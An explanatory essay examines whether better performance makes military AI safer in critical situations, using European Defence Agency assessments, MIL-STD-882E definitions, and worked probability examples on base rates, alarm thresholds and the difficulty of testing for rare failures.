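# Whether higher performance makes military AI safer in critical situations

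## What performance, safety and a critical situation mean

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to steer drones, recognise objects in sensor data, warn of threats and advise commanders. Developers keep improving these systems so that they make fewer errors, work faster and take on more tasks. Some people who assess them for defence expect these improvements to make them safer too, especially when a mission turns dangerous. Others expect the improvements to lead to new failures, less attentive operators and bolder use. They disagree partly because "performance", "safety" and "critical" each have more than one meaning in defence engineering.

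### A drone and an unexpected aircraft

Suppose a reconnaissance drone has to photograph a bridge and fly home. Halfway to the bridge, it meets a light aircraft that has no flight plan and does not transmit its position. The drone has to avoid the aircraft and still photograph the bridge.

The European Defence Agency (EDA), the European Union's body for defence cooperation, describes a similar case in its *Use Cases for AI in Defence Annex* (2025). A drone learns to avoid collisions through reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The EDA's experts name "non-cooperative intruders" as one of the main difficulties. They also suggest that developers could include shorter mission time among the training goals, so the same software may have to learn both to avoid collisions and to finish quickly.

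Performance is how well the drone does its assigned task. A capability gain means that it can do an old task better or take on a new one. Safety is freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, damage to property or harm to the environment. A critical situation is a moment in a mission when a wrong or late reaction can cause serious harm, such as the seconds in which the two aircraft close on each other. Most of the flight is unlike those seconds, so hours of good flying may reveal little about how the drone will handle them.

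Engineers specify and test the drone for certain conditions, called its operational design domain, such as daylight, moderate wind and aircraft above a certain size. If the intruder is a white glider against cloud, and the training images contained no gliders, the drone faces a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. The recognition software will still return an answer, usually with a confidence figure. Calibration is the match between that figure and how often the software is right. If it gives 90% confidence for each of a thousand sightings, it should be right in 900 of them. If it is right in only 600, anyone who relies on the figure will be wrong four times as often as they expect. For such cases engineers can add run-time assurance, a separate and simpler mechanism that monitors the main controller and overrides it before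 the drone breaks a safety limit. One example is a rule that forces a turn whenever anything comes within 300 metres.

A remote pilot watches all this. As the European Defence Agency points out, a learned system may be unable to show the pilot its whole path in advance, so the pilot has to judge from performance readings whether the manoeuvre will work. A pilot who has seen it work two hundred times may stop checking, which psychologists call automation complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, for example when the pilot sees the aircraft on another screen but still accepts the software's "clear". Fratricide is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, such as shooting down the aircraft as an enemy when it belongs to an ally. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safety measures.

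### Five things called performance

Accuracy is the most familiar aspect of performance. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness Properties Annex* (2025) defines it as the degree to which models and data correctly reflect the true value of what they describe, in a particular context of use. The usual measure is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions. According to the annex, this ratio is a poor measure when one class of cases is rare. Aircraft on a collision course are one such class.

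Suppose the drone's camera takes 10,000 images and ten of them show an aircraft. Software that always reports a clear sky is 99.9% accurate but misses every aircraft. A second version finds nine of the ten and raises 50 false alarms. Its accuracy is lower, at 99.49%, but its recall (the share of real aircraft that it finds) is 90%. Its precision (the share of alarms that are real) is only about 15%, and the false alarms will annoy the pilot and lengthen the flight. For rare classes, the EDA recommends the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

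Speed can mean a short reaction time or a short mission. In a scenario in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), software filters out corrupted data before processing, which shortens the system's response time without loss of accuracy. A faster response lets the drone turn earlier, but training that rewards a short mission can favour narrow passes over wide detours.

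The range of functions grows when AI extends an existing function or adds a new one. A drone that can now fly at night has gained a function, but its accuracy by day is unchanged and its accuracy at night may be worse. One of the fictional scenarios in the white paper describes an obstacle detector with better recognition but also a "non-negligible risk of false recognition". The European Defence Agency classes this scenario as a risk.

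Autonomy is the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. For weapons, the European Defence Agency adopts five levels from the scholars Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini:

1. A human selects the targets and starts any attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. The program selects targets and a human must approve each attack.
4. The program selects and attacks under the eye of a human who can abort.
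5. The program does both without further human involvement.

Moving up this scale changes who can catch an error, and perhaps how soon, but it does not make the program better at telling a tank from a bus. Even the EDA's experts classify autonomy in two ways, listing it among the safety properties in the annex and under system performance in the white paper's scenarios.

Finally, mission success means that the drone brings back the photographs. It can succeed even if it passes within ten metres of the light aircraft, and it can fail because it turned back to avoid a flock of birds. The European Defence Agency's experts list speed, function gain and mission accomplishment as separate items in their checklist for judging the effects of AI, but they add that the items are not independent.

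An assessor cannot tell from any of the five whether good results will last when conditions change. The European Defence Agency has other terms for that. "Model correctness" means maintaining performance under normal conditions within the operational design domain. "Robustness" means maintaining it under any circumstances, which is very hard to achieve. "Reliability" is consistently correct behaviour in operation, and the proposed measures include results on slightly unfamiliar data, the ability to detect data very different from the training data, and calibration. The white glider is a question of robustness and reliability, so a high score for correctness would not settle it.

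### Safety in the American standard

The European Defence Agency takes its safety vocabulary for military aviation from the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E, System Safety* (2012), which American defence programmes use to identify hazards and manage risks. The standard's definition of safety covers occupational illness and loss of equipment, among other harms.

"Safety-critical" describes any condition, event, operation, process or item whose failure could lead to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, the two most severe classes. A mishap is Catastrophic if it causes death, permanent total disability, or a loss of $10 million or more. It is Critical if it causes permanent partial disability, injuries that may hospitalize at least three people, or a loss of between $1 million and $10 million. Losing a $12 million drone at sea is therefore Catastrophic, even if nobody was nearby.

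"Mission-critical" applies to items whose failure could prevent the mission or remove an essential capability. On the reconnaissance drone, the camera that photographs the bridge is mission-critical because the flight is pointless without it, but its failure endangers no one. The collision-avoidance function is safety-critical, and navigation is both. The European Defence Agency also credits this second definition to MIL-STD-882E, but "mission-critical" is not among the 49 terms defined in the 2012 text. The distinction is still useful, though it has less authority than the white paper suggests.

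The definition of "system safety" matters more for the argument about performance than the definition of "safety". Safety means freedom from harmful conditions, which no aircraft fully achieves. System safety is the engineering and management work that aims at "acceptable risk within the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability, time, and cost". Risk here combines the severity of a mishap with its probability, and assessors place each hazard on a matrix of the two. An engineer who follows the standard therefore already weighs safety against what the system has to achieve.

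### Accidents and attacks

The European Defence Agency separates safety from survivability, which is an aircraft's capability to avoid or withstand a man-made hostile environment. Safety deals with accidental hazards, and the agency's example is a switch that prevents a missile from firing on the ground. Survivability deals with intentional hazards, and its measures include stealth, armour, flares, and backup sources of position in case an enemy jams satellite navigation. The agency treats survivability as a mission-critical capability and concludes that it does not contribute to the overall safety of the aircraft. Both kinds of hazard can kill the crew, but the agency sorts them by origin.

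The same fast reaction by the same software can be a matter of safety or of survivability, depending on what the drone is avoiding. If a drone detects an object on a collision course and turns hard to the left, the turn is a safety function when the object is a lost light aircraft, but a matter of survivability when it is an interceptor that an enemy sent to ram the drone. Both are critical situations. A trial in which drones dodge interceptors is therefore evidence about survivability. It does not prove that the drones are safe among civilian traffic, where the other aircraft behave differently and a wrong turn may hit a third party.

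Accidents and hostile acts are not always easy to separate. Suppose an enemy jams the drone's navigation and the drone drifts into the path of an airliner. The cause is hostile, but for the passengers it is an accident. The US Department of Defense defines a mishap by its result, as an event that leads to unintentional death, injury or damage, so a collision with the airliner would count. Classifying events by their cause works well for allocating design requirements, but less well for counting the people a system may hurt.

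### Whose safety

No one is on board the drone, so the people at risk are elsewhere. The European Defence Agency lists nearby pilots among those involved in its collision-avoidance case, and identifies the people subject to the system as allies, neutral parties and opponents. The US Department of Defense requires programmes to consider possible effects on personnel, infrastructure, defence systems, the public and the environment, but does not include opponents in that list.

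Civilians in a war zone were explicitly mentioned only later. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), a conference presentation, describes a change to MIL-STD-882E that the Department issued on 27 September 2023. The change added a definition of civilian harm that covers death, injury and damage to civilian objects from military operations during hostilities. The plan behind it called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as a pre-planned abort after launch. The change extends the standard somewhat beyond accidents in the ordinary sense, because a weapon that works exactly as intended can still harm civilians.

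These interests can conflict. An air-defence system that fires sooner protects the troops beneath it but leaves less time to recognise an airliner or an allied jet. In a crisis between two states, each side's safety also depends partly on the other's. If the unexpected aircraft is an opponent's patrol plane near a disputed border, a collision could start the shooting that both governments hoped to avoid. Neither the definition of safety nor that of survivability covers escalation.

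### Two things called a trade-off

People speak of a trade-off between safety and performance in two very different situations. Someone may choose a different balance while the technology stays the same, or the technology may improve, which can increase both.

If the drone's camera detects another aircraft at a range $R$ and the two approach each other at a speed $v$, the time left to react is $t = R/v$. The numbers below are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real ones.

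| Camera range | Closing speed | Time to react |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 100 m/s | 20 s |
| 2 km | 125 m/s | 16 s |
| 4 km | 125 m/s | 32 s |
| 4 km | 250 m/s | 16 s |

With the 2-kilometre camera, a commander who chooses a faster mission gives up four seconds of warning. The commander has to balance speed against warning time, and no engineer can remove that choice. A 4-kilometre camera allows both a faster flight and a longer warning. (The EDA's "Safety-Performance trade-off" is of this kind despite its name, since it describes higher performance as the means of meeting safety requirements.) But if the commander uses the whole gain for speed and then flies a little faster still, as in the last row, the drone with the better camera has less time to react than the old one had at 100 metres per second. Whether a capability gain makes a mission safer therefore depends on both what the technology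 allows and how its owners use it.

### The two answers

On one view, higher performance makes military AI safer in critical situations because a system that detects and decides better makes fewer harmful errors. It also reacts sooner, and a late reaction in these situations can be as bad as a wrong one.

The opposing view is that performance on the assigned task is weak evidence of how a system will behave in the rare moments when lives are at stake, and that a more capable system can fail in ways the older one did not. As a system improves, operators also check it less and commanders send it on riskier missions.

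The evidence comes from very different sources. Defence experts have recorded their judgements, and probability theory limits what any test can establish. Researchers have tested models on unfamiliar data, flown learned controllers with and without separate safety layers, observed people supervising automation, and put language models in charge of simulated crises. Collision-avoidance and air-defence systems have been in service for decades. Economists and strategists have modelled how rivals use a technical advantage, and safety assessors have rules for deciding how much risk a given advantage is worth.

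## The European Defence Agency's expert assessment

The European Defence Agency's May 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI contains an unusually direct statement that higher performance makes AI safer. This is entry PER-04 in the paper's checklist for judging the effects of AI. It reflects the judgement of specialists who discussed the subject for about a year, and they report no experiments to support it.

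### Who wrote it

The paper grew out of a workshop in September 2023. More than 200 people attended, and companies and universities sent in 50 proposals. Volunteers from industry, universities, research institutes and defence ministries then formed a working group. Six sub-groups wrote drafts in parallel, and the members later merged and edited them.

Ten of the sixteen named authors worked for companies, including the aircraft manufacturer Airbus, the electronics group Thales and the missile maker MBDA. Three came from the Italian and Romanian defence ministries, two from universities and one from the agency itself. Many of them therefore know how engineers design and certify military AI, but work for firms that have an interest in selling it. They still compiled a long list of risks, so that interest didn't determine all their findings. The EU's defence ministries approved the version submitted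 in December 2024, but the European Defence Agency offers the paper as "food for thought" and it is not binding.

### What PER-04 claims

The checklist has 31 entries in six groups, ranging from system performance to human values. Entry PER-04, in the performance group, is titled "Safety-Performance trade-off". In it, the European Defence Agency says that increased performance "ensures fulfilment of safety requirements during mission accomplishment" and so allows the system to react better to critical situations.

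The agency's assessment makes separate claims about safety requirements and reactions to critical situations, and either can be true without the other. Engineers write safety requirements beforehand, such as a maximum number of failures per flight hour. A reaction to a critical situation is what the system does at one moment. A drone can meet every written requirement and still fly into a glider because none of the requirements covered gliders. Another drone may avoid gliders very well but fail certification because its developers can't explain how it does so.

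The group also doesn't define "critical situation". A footnote on the phrase refers to the appendix on "safety-critical" and "mission-critical", but PER-04 could concern either.

In the group's one illustration, developers improve a machine-learning component so that it fails less often when a military aircraft flies over civil areas, and the lower failure rate meets a safety objective for certification. This is a favourable case for PER-04, because the performance measure that improves is the failure rate itself. But it supports only the claim about requirements, since it contains no critical situation. It also relies on the dangerous failures being among those that disappear. Suppose a component fails ten times in 100,000 flight hours, and nine of the failures blur an image for a second while one causes a wrong turn near the ground. If a new version removes eight of the blurred images,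 the failure rate falls by 80%, but the wrong turn is as likely as before.

### The five-step method

PER-04 is a characteristic in a five-step method for comparing military systems with and without AI. The European Defence Agency's experts want to know whether AI improves operations or modernises equipment at an affordable cost, and whether it increases the risks for society.

1. **Identify characteristics.** Experts list what AI might affect. Besides the 31 checklist entries, they can use 45 technical properties, such as robustness, and 18 requirements that concern human operators.
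2. **Select the relevant ones.** The group suggests putting human life and safety first and cost and operation second. It also recommends attention to features peculiar to defence, and to any gain in capability relative to what the opponent can do.
3. **Describe the use.** The assessors set out the system's purpose, its AI component, its surroundings and the people who use, develop or regulate it.
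4. **Apply the characteristics.** They look for features of the system that affect each characteristic, list the good and bad effects, and mark the characteristic O for opportunity, R for risk or N for neutral.
5. **Judge the balance.** They decide whether the opportunities and risks together are acceptable. Where they see no gain, they assume a neutral impact.

The PER-04 entry concerns AI that performs better than before, but this method compares a system that has AI with one that has none. A drone with mediocre collision-avoidance software may well be safer than a drone without any, but a better version of the software would not necessarily be safer still, particularly in the rare situations where people die.

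### The ratings in the use cases

The European Defence Agency's annex describes nine uses of military AI. The group rated PER-04 in only three of them.

In aerial refuelling, a tanker passes fuel to another aircraft through a rigid boom or a hose. Conventional computer vision already finds and tracks the receiving aircraft and calculates the path of the boom. The use case adds machine learning to handle more kinds of light, background and aircraft. The group rated PER-04 an opportunity here because operators would have less mental work, could attend to other critical parts of the job and would tire less. The expected gain in safety comes from relieving the operator, although PER-04 is about better reactions by the software. The gain also depends on what operators do with the attention they save, which psychologists have studied in vigilance experiments.

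The group rated PER-04 a risk in a case about the failure of a decision aid. A network of radars, cameras and microphones covers a country's airspace. AI decides how to use the sensors, tracks hostile drones and directs weapons against them. Then some of the sensors fail or lose their connection. The operators are used to the full picture and must now piece it together by talking to one another. This gives them more work and takes more time, and the group expects that the delay could lead to deaths or cause the mission to fail.

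The two ratings seem to conflict because the experts answered a different question about each system. They assumed that the refuelling system works and rated it an opportunity all nine times, but they assumed that the sensor network has failed and rated it a risk every time. The ratings might have been reversed if the experts had asked what happens when the refuelling software loses track of an aircraft a few metres from the boom, or how many drones the sensor network finds on an ordinary night.

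The R for the sensor network is also ambiguous. When sensors drop out, performance and safety both fall, which agrees with PER-04. But the operators are in trouble partly because the network worked so well that they came to depend on it, which counts against PER-04. The annex contains no explanation of this rating, so a reader can't tell which of the two the assessors meant.

The remaining rating is for a drone that attacks targets on its own. The European Defence Agency's experts marked PER-04 an opportunity. Their description suggests this is because no soldiers have to be near the target and an operator could instruct the drone never to fire on people in a given area. But they also marked robustness, predictability and controllability as risks. The instruction protects only people the drone recognises as people, and it may not recognise someone who is under a tarpaulin or seen from an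 unusual angle. It is hard to see how PER-04 can be an opportunity here if robustness is a risk, and the experts don't discuss the conflict.

Collision avoidance by drones, the case closest to the wording of PER-04, is one of the six without a rating. The experts counted speed, added functions, usability and mission success as opportunities in that case, but they were more cautious about safety and mentioned concerns about the reliability and robustness of learned systems in unpredictable environments. They also left out PER-04 for a tactical decision aid, where they counted faster responses as an opportunity and reliability as a risk. In mission training, they feared that people who rely heavily on AI would develop blind spots. They gave no letters for automated cyber defence, but warned that the software might mistake harmless behaviour for an attack, and that a counterattack could damage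 power plants or life-support systems.

The case on certification bears on PER-04 in another way. Developers of military AI will have to show that an aircraft is airworthy and, in an additional process called qualification, that it can perform its mission. Good mission performance therefore doesn't excuse them from proving safety.

### The group's own warnings

The European Defence Agency's *Risk Assessment Guideline for AI-Based Systems Annex* (2025) gives a more careful account of how performance relates to safety. According to the annex, an accurate model makes the right decisions when they are needed, and robustness helps keep those decisions right in adverse conditions. PER-04 does not include robustness as a condition.

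The annex lists "Unknown Behaviour in rare critical situations" as one of the risks. Dangerous conditions seldom occur and are hard to reproduce, so developers have few examples for training or testing. The system may then behave wrongly or unpredictably when such a situation arises. The group recommends collecting data on every possible situation, however improbable, and filling the gaps with synthetic data. It also recommends monitoring the system in use and retraining it on the cases it got wrong. These measures are sensible, but the group notes in the collision-avoidance case that it is hard to make simulated data accurate and representative. Developers can also simulate only the situations they think of, so a drone trained on simulated gliders may still encounter something they left out, such as a balloon.

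Developers may also misjudge how well a system performs. If they gather test data in the same way as training data, they can overestimate the system's accuracy, and it then performs worse in real use than in testing. The system may also give high confidence to wrong answers. In both cases the better score overstates how reliable the system is, and a commander who relies on it will take more risk than intended.

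The European Defence Agency warns that loose metrics can lead to poor safety, while overly strict ones can make a system inefficient. It advises assessors to adapt the metric to the context. Two systems with identical accuracy can differ greatly in safety, depending on how they are used. If software misclassifies an object in one frame of a video, the mistake may do no harm because other frames follow, but the same mistake decides the outcome if the system takes only a single picture.

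An enemy can alter an image so slightly that a person notices nothing but the software misreads it. Developers can train a model to resist such attacks, but the group notes that these defences may reduce its overall performance and efficiency. An assessor who picked the model with the best score could therefore choose one that is easier to deceive.

The white paper's table of fictional illustrations contains two more examples that don't fit PER-04. One is the obstacle detector, which could recognise an obstacle that isn't there and cause the aircraft to turn, perhaps towards another aircraft. The other is an AI system that takes over a phase of flight in which pilots often make errors, such as the approach to landing, and the pilots gradually lose the skill to fly it themselves. Then wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, causes the AI to switch off, and a pilot who is out of practice has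 to take over in a critical situation. The European Defence Agency recommends continuous training with and without the system. This takes flying or simulator time, and the need for it is easy to overlook while the automation works well.

War adds pressure to update software quickly. The European Defence Agency describes an enemy who covers anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight. A fighter aircraft's detector no longer finds them, so its users want a retrained model before the next mission. Repeating the full approval process could take too long. The agency's expert group wants approval authorities to help formalise a trade-off between the mission's aims and the safety of the system and its users. Retraining improves detection of the camouflaged batteries, but a short test leaves less chance of discovering what else has changed in the model. The group also expects AI to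 increase the need for run-time assurance, because it is harder to check everything in advance.

The chapter on human factors explicitly raises, but does not answer, the questions of whether technical advances necessarily make the whole system of people and machines safer and whether faster decisions are the best ones. This doubt contrasts with the word "ensures" in PER-04, possibly because different sub-groups wrote the two passages.

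### How much the ratings can support

Every entry in the checklist is worded as an opportunity, as the column heading shows. PER-04 describes the result that assessors hope for, and they then have to decide whether a particular system achieves it. Quoting it as the group's finding would therefore be a mistake. The favourable wording may still influence assessors, because they read only the good outcome and have to imagine the bad one. This is difficult for PER-04, as the ambiguous R for the sensor network shows.

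The illustrations are also weak evidence. The group acknowledges that they are fictional, and they were not meant to show how often better performance improves safety.

More seriously, the European method has no scale or weights. An R can stand for a nuisance or a crash that kills a hundred people, and an O for a slightly less tired operator or a whole crew saved. Unlike the matrix in MIL-STD-882E, the letters don't separate severity from probability. The method's fifth step has no rule for combining the letters, and none of the nine use cases ends with a decision on whether the balance is acceptable. So the group never shows how it would weigh the armed drone's opportunity under PER-04 against the risks to its robustness and control.

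The letters aren't fully consistent either. Under the method's rules, a system that brings no perceptible gain has a neutral impact. Yet when the group imagined an AI component that replaces a conventional one without adding any function, it marked the change as a risk. That choice is defensible, since new technology may bring new faults and here it brings no benefit, but another assessor could follow the written rule and mark the same change as neutral.

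Measurements could settle some of these disagreements, but the European Defence Agency lists no metric for autonomy, function gain or certification. This is a problem for PER-04, because the improved component in its illustration is supposed to achieve certification.

The group's main defence is that it promised only initial guidance, which is how the European Defence Agency describes the use-case analysis. The agency recommends projects to develop the cases further, admits that many factors can bias an assessment, and calls for teams that include ethicists, engineers, regulators and public authorities. A numerical score for a system that nobody has built yet might only make a guess look like a measurement.

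The white paper also includes measurement at a later stage, in its proposed process for buying AI systems. Before the critical design review, the buyer assesses the risks, and the developers build countermeasures into the design. Each risk has metrics, so that trials can show whether the countermeasures work and the people responsible can decide whether to accept the residual risk. For aerial refuelling, testers might count how often the software loses track of an aircraft at night or in cloud, and how often the operator notices in time.

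## What probability and statistics show

The European Defence Agency's experts rated effects with letters and had no figures to support the ratings. Simple arithmetic is still enough to work out what must be true for a better-performing system to cause less harm, and how much testing it would take to check whether it is true.

### Expected harm

Expected harm is the average harm a fleet would cause if the same year happened many times over. It is the product of four quantities:

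$$H = M \times s \times p \times h$$

Here $M$ is the number of missions, $s$ the average number of critical situations per mission, $p$ the chance that the system fails in such a situation, and $h$ the harm per failure. The improvement PER-04 describes lowers $p$. The other three depend largely on how often, where and with what payload people use the system.

A hypothetical fleet of drones flies 1,000 missions a year and meets an average of 0.02 critical situations per mission, or 20 a year. If the drones fail in 10% of these situations, the expected number of failures is 2 a year. An upgrade that cuts the failure chance to 4% lowers this to 0.8. But if the upgrade leads the owners to fly 3,000 missions a year, the drones will meet 60 critical situations and the expected number of failures will be 2.4, more than before the upgrade. Failures return to their old level when the number of missions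 grows by the old failure chance divided by the new one, which is a factor of 2.5 here. The upgrade therefore reduces total harm as long as the fleet flies fewer than 2,500 missions a year.

Each mission is still safer than before, with 0.8 failures per 1,000 missions instead of 2. That rate matters to soldiers who rely on a drone for a single patrol, but villagers who live under the flight path will care about the yearly total. The extra missions may also replace more dangerous ones, such as helicopter flights with four people on board, in which case an assessor should subtract the harm those flights would have caused.

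Expected failures are averages, so the actual number varies from year to year. With 2 expected failures, the fleet has a 14% chance of a year without any. With 0.8, the chance is 45%. One year with no failures, or with one crash, is therefore weak evidence of whether the upgrade worked.

Multiplying averages can also give the wrong result when a system fails most often where failure does the most damage. Suppose half of the drone's critical situations involve birds, where a collision causes 1 unit of harm, and half involve light aircraft, where it causes 10. The software fails in 1% of the encounters with birds and 19% of those with aircraft. Multiplying the average failure chance of 10% by the average harm of 5.5 gives 0.55 units per situation. The true figure is 0.955, because nearly all the failures are collisions with aircraft. Assessors can avoid this mistake by calculating the harm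 for each kind of situation and adding up the results.

### Averages and rare cases

The same problem affects accuracy scores. In the next invented example, 1% of the cases are critical. A new version of some recognition software raises accuracy on ordinary cases from 95% to 98%, but accuracy on critical cases falls from 80% to 60%. Overall accuracy still rises from 94.85% to 97.62%. In 10,000 cases, the errors are:

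| Version | Errors in 9,900 ordinary cases | Errors in 100 critical cases | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 495 | 20 | 515 |
| New | 198 | 40 | 238 |

The new version makes fewer than half as many errors in total, but twice as many where people could die.

The arithmetic alone leaves open whether critical accuracy rises with overall accuracy, but there is a reason to expect that it sometimes will not. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains machine learning to military readers as drawing a curve through data points. The curve follows the truth closely where the points are dense but can stray far from it where they are sparse. Adding a million images of ordinary traffic improves the curve where the points are dense, while critical situations tend to lie where they are sparse.

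An assessor can score the critical cases separately, but this only works if the test set contains enough of them. A random set of 1,000 images would contain about ten critical ones. The old version would get about eight right and the new one about six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Small gains in accuracy can matter a great deal when a task consists of many decisions. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that is 95% accurate on single images but has to examine up to 30 images of each item. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 30 images is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 78.5%. At 98% accuracy, it would be about 45%. A drone that classifies objects all the way to the bridge could benefit in the same way. The benefit is smaller if errors cluster, for instance because the sun blinds the camera for 30 images in a row.

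### Alarms and base rates

An air-defence system follows each object in the sky as a "track", and its software flags the tracks that look hostile. In an invented but fairly typical case, 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, and the software raises an alarm for 99% of the hostile tracks and 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are hostile and cause 99 alarms, while the other 99,900 cause 999. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are real. Although the software is 99% accurate, a crew that fired at every alarm would shoot at about ten harmless aircraft for each hostile one.

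If the developers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the number of false alarms falls to about 100, and half the alarms are real. In this case, higher performance makes the system safer for everyone who isn't hostile.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how many tracks are hostile. During a mass attack in which 1 track in 10 is hostile, 92% of the alarms from the original software, with its 1% false-alarm rate, are real. A crew that learned to trust the alarms during the attack would be badly wrong to trust the same software as much on the following quiet night.

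The software scores every track and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, which takes an afternoon, or by building a detector that separates hostile from harmless tracks more accurately. These two methods have very different consequences. The figures below are again for 100,000 tracks, and the 15 misses at the higher threshold are an assumption.

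| Change | Hostile tracks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| Higher threshold | 15 | 100 | 46% |
| Better detector | 1 | 100 | 50% |

The new threshold shifts danger from the aircraft to the troops below, but a buyer who looked only at the last column could mistake it for a technical advance.

Engineers usually compare detectors with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve, and a better detector has a higher curve. But Salako and Muhammad (2026) warn in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that ROC curves can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other. In the air-defence example, false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%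 appear at almost the same point on the graph, but most alarms are wrong at the first rate and half are right at the second. A plot of precision against recall shows this difference clearly.

No detector comes with a correct threshold, because the choice depends on what each error costs. If a missed attack costs $C_m$ and a wrong shot costs $C_f$, then shooting does less expected harm than waiting when the probability that the track is hostile exceeds

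$$\frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

Suppose an air-defence crew is protecting 20 soldiers, and the aircraft it is tracking may be either hostile or an allied jet with two people on board. If only lives counted, the crew should fire when the aircraft is more than 9% likely to be hostile. If the aircraft may instead be an airliner with 180 people on board, the threshold is 90%. This calculation leaves out the law, alliances and the risk of escalation, so it can't settle the decision. But the two thresholds are so far apart that no single setting could suit both cases.

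Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an alarm system's contribution to risk depends on its false and missed alarms, its display and the training of its operators. This makes it hard to say whether a new system is safer than the old one. They conclude that the comparison is easy only if the new system mimics the old one almost perfectly, but people rarely buy a new system to get the same behaviour.

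### Testing for rare failures

So far the failure rates have been given. In practice someone has to measure them, and the rarer the failure, the longer this takes.

If a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Testers usually ask which failure rates would make a clean record very unlikely, say less than 5% likely. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives approximately

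$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To claim one in a million, they need 3 million clean trials. "Confidence" has a narrow meaning here. It means that a system with a worse failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, which is not the same as a 95% probability that the system is good.

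The drone fleet's owners might want proof that the upgraded software fails in fewer than 10% of critical situations, the old software's failure rate. That takes 29 situations in a row without a failure. At 0.02 situations per mission, they would have to fly about 1,450 missions. Because the upgraded software actually fails in 4% of critical situations, it would have only a 31% chance of passing. A longer test that permits a few failures would give it a better chance, but would require even more missions.

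Treating the tests as independent is also a strong assumption. A drone's 300 sorties over the same desert in the same week are hardly 300 independent tests. If they cover only ten different conditions, a record with no failures is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, not 1%. To address such dependence, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models tests in which the chance of failure depends on whether the previous run failed.

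Self-driving cars are the best-known example of how hard it is to prove by testing that a system rarely fails. The United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a car maker would need about 275 million miles without a death to claim with 95% confidence that its cars have no higher death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that proving reliability could take hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles, which existing test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive.

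Aviation is stricter still. Civil airliners have a requirement of fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, or one in a billion. This isn't an absurd demand. As Littlewood and Strigini note, it leaves about a 10% chance that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will suffer at least one such failure in thirty years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They then asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after $t_0$ hours of flawless operation. The probability of another $t$ hours without a failure is

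$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. To conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, an observer must first watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

In the same year, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that may fail with probability $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for about 1.14 million years on average before it failed, and 10,000 copies tested together would still take an average of 114 years to produce a single failure. One failure is far too few for a reliable estimate. Fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely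 afford more than ten copies.

Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing gains in reliability. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure records from the testing of a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated mean time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.7, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, with no limit on how serious it may be. Retraining a model changes much more than a typical repair does, so this risk is probably greater.

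Military requirements are often lower than civil ones, which makes some of them testable. Showing that a system fails no more than once per 1,000 missions takes about 3,000 missions without a failure, which a large drone force could fly. Littlewood and Strigini see a trade-off behind the lower requirements, since protection from the enemy depends largely on sophisticated technology, while protection from the system's own faults would call for simple, conservative designs. Another solution is to require less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidance for nuclear plants did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the plants also had to have separate safety mechanisms. Run-time assurance is based on the same idea.

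### Simulation

Simulation is most useful for estimating $p$, the chance of failure in a critical situation. Real drones have to fly 1,450 missions to meet 29 such situations by chance, but a simulator can stage them in an afternoon. Simulation can't provide an estimate of $s$, which depends on how often gliders and jammers appear where the drones actually fly.

Testers can also simulate rare events more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. If gliders appear on 1 flight in 1,000 but on half of the simulated flights, each simulated failure with a glider counts as 1/500 of a failure. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of how often gliders appear. If they really appear on 1 flight in 100, the calculated risk from gliders is ten times too low.

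Software that handles fewer inputs per day can generally be tested faster. Butler and Finelli assumed that a test takes a tenth of a second per input. A controller that handles ten inputs a second then needs the full 1.14 million years, but a program that handles one input a day needs only 1.3 years. The second figure is optimistic because programs with infrequent inputs tend to do more computing on each one. Flight control is closer to the first case. Software that gives a commander one recommendation a day is closer to the second, but somebody has to decide whether each recommendation was right, which may take longer than the calculation.

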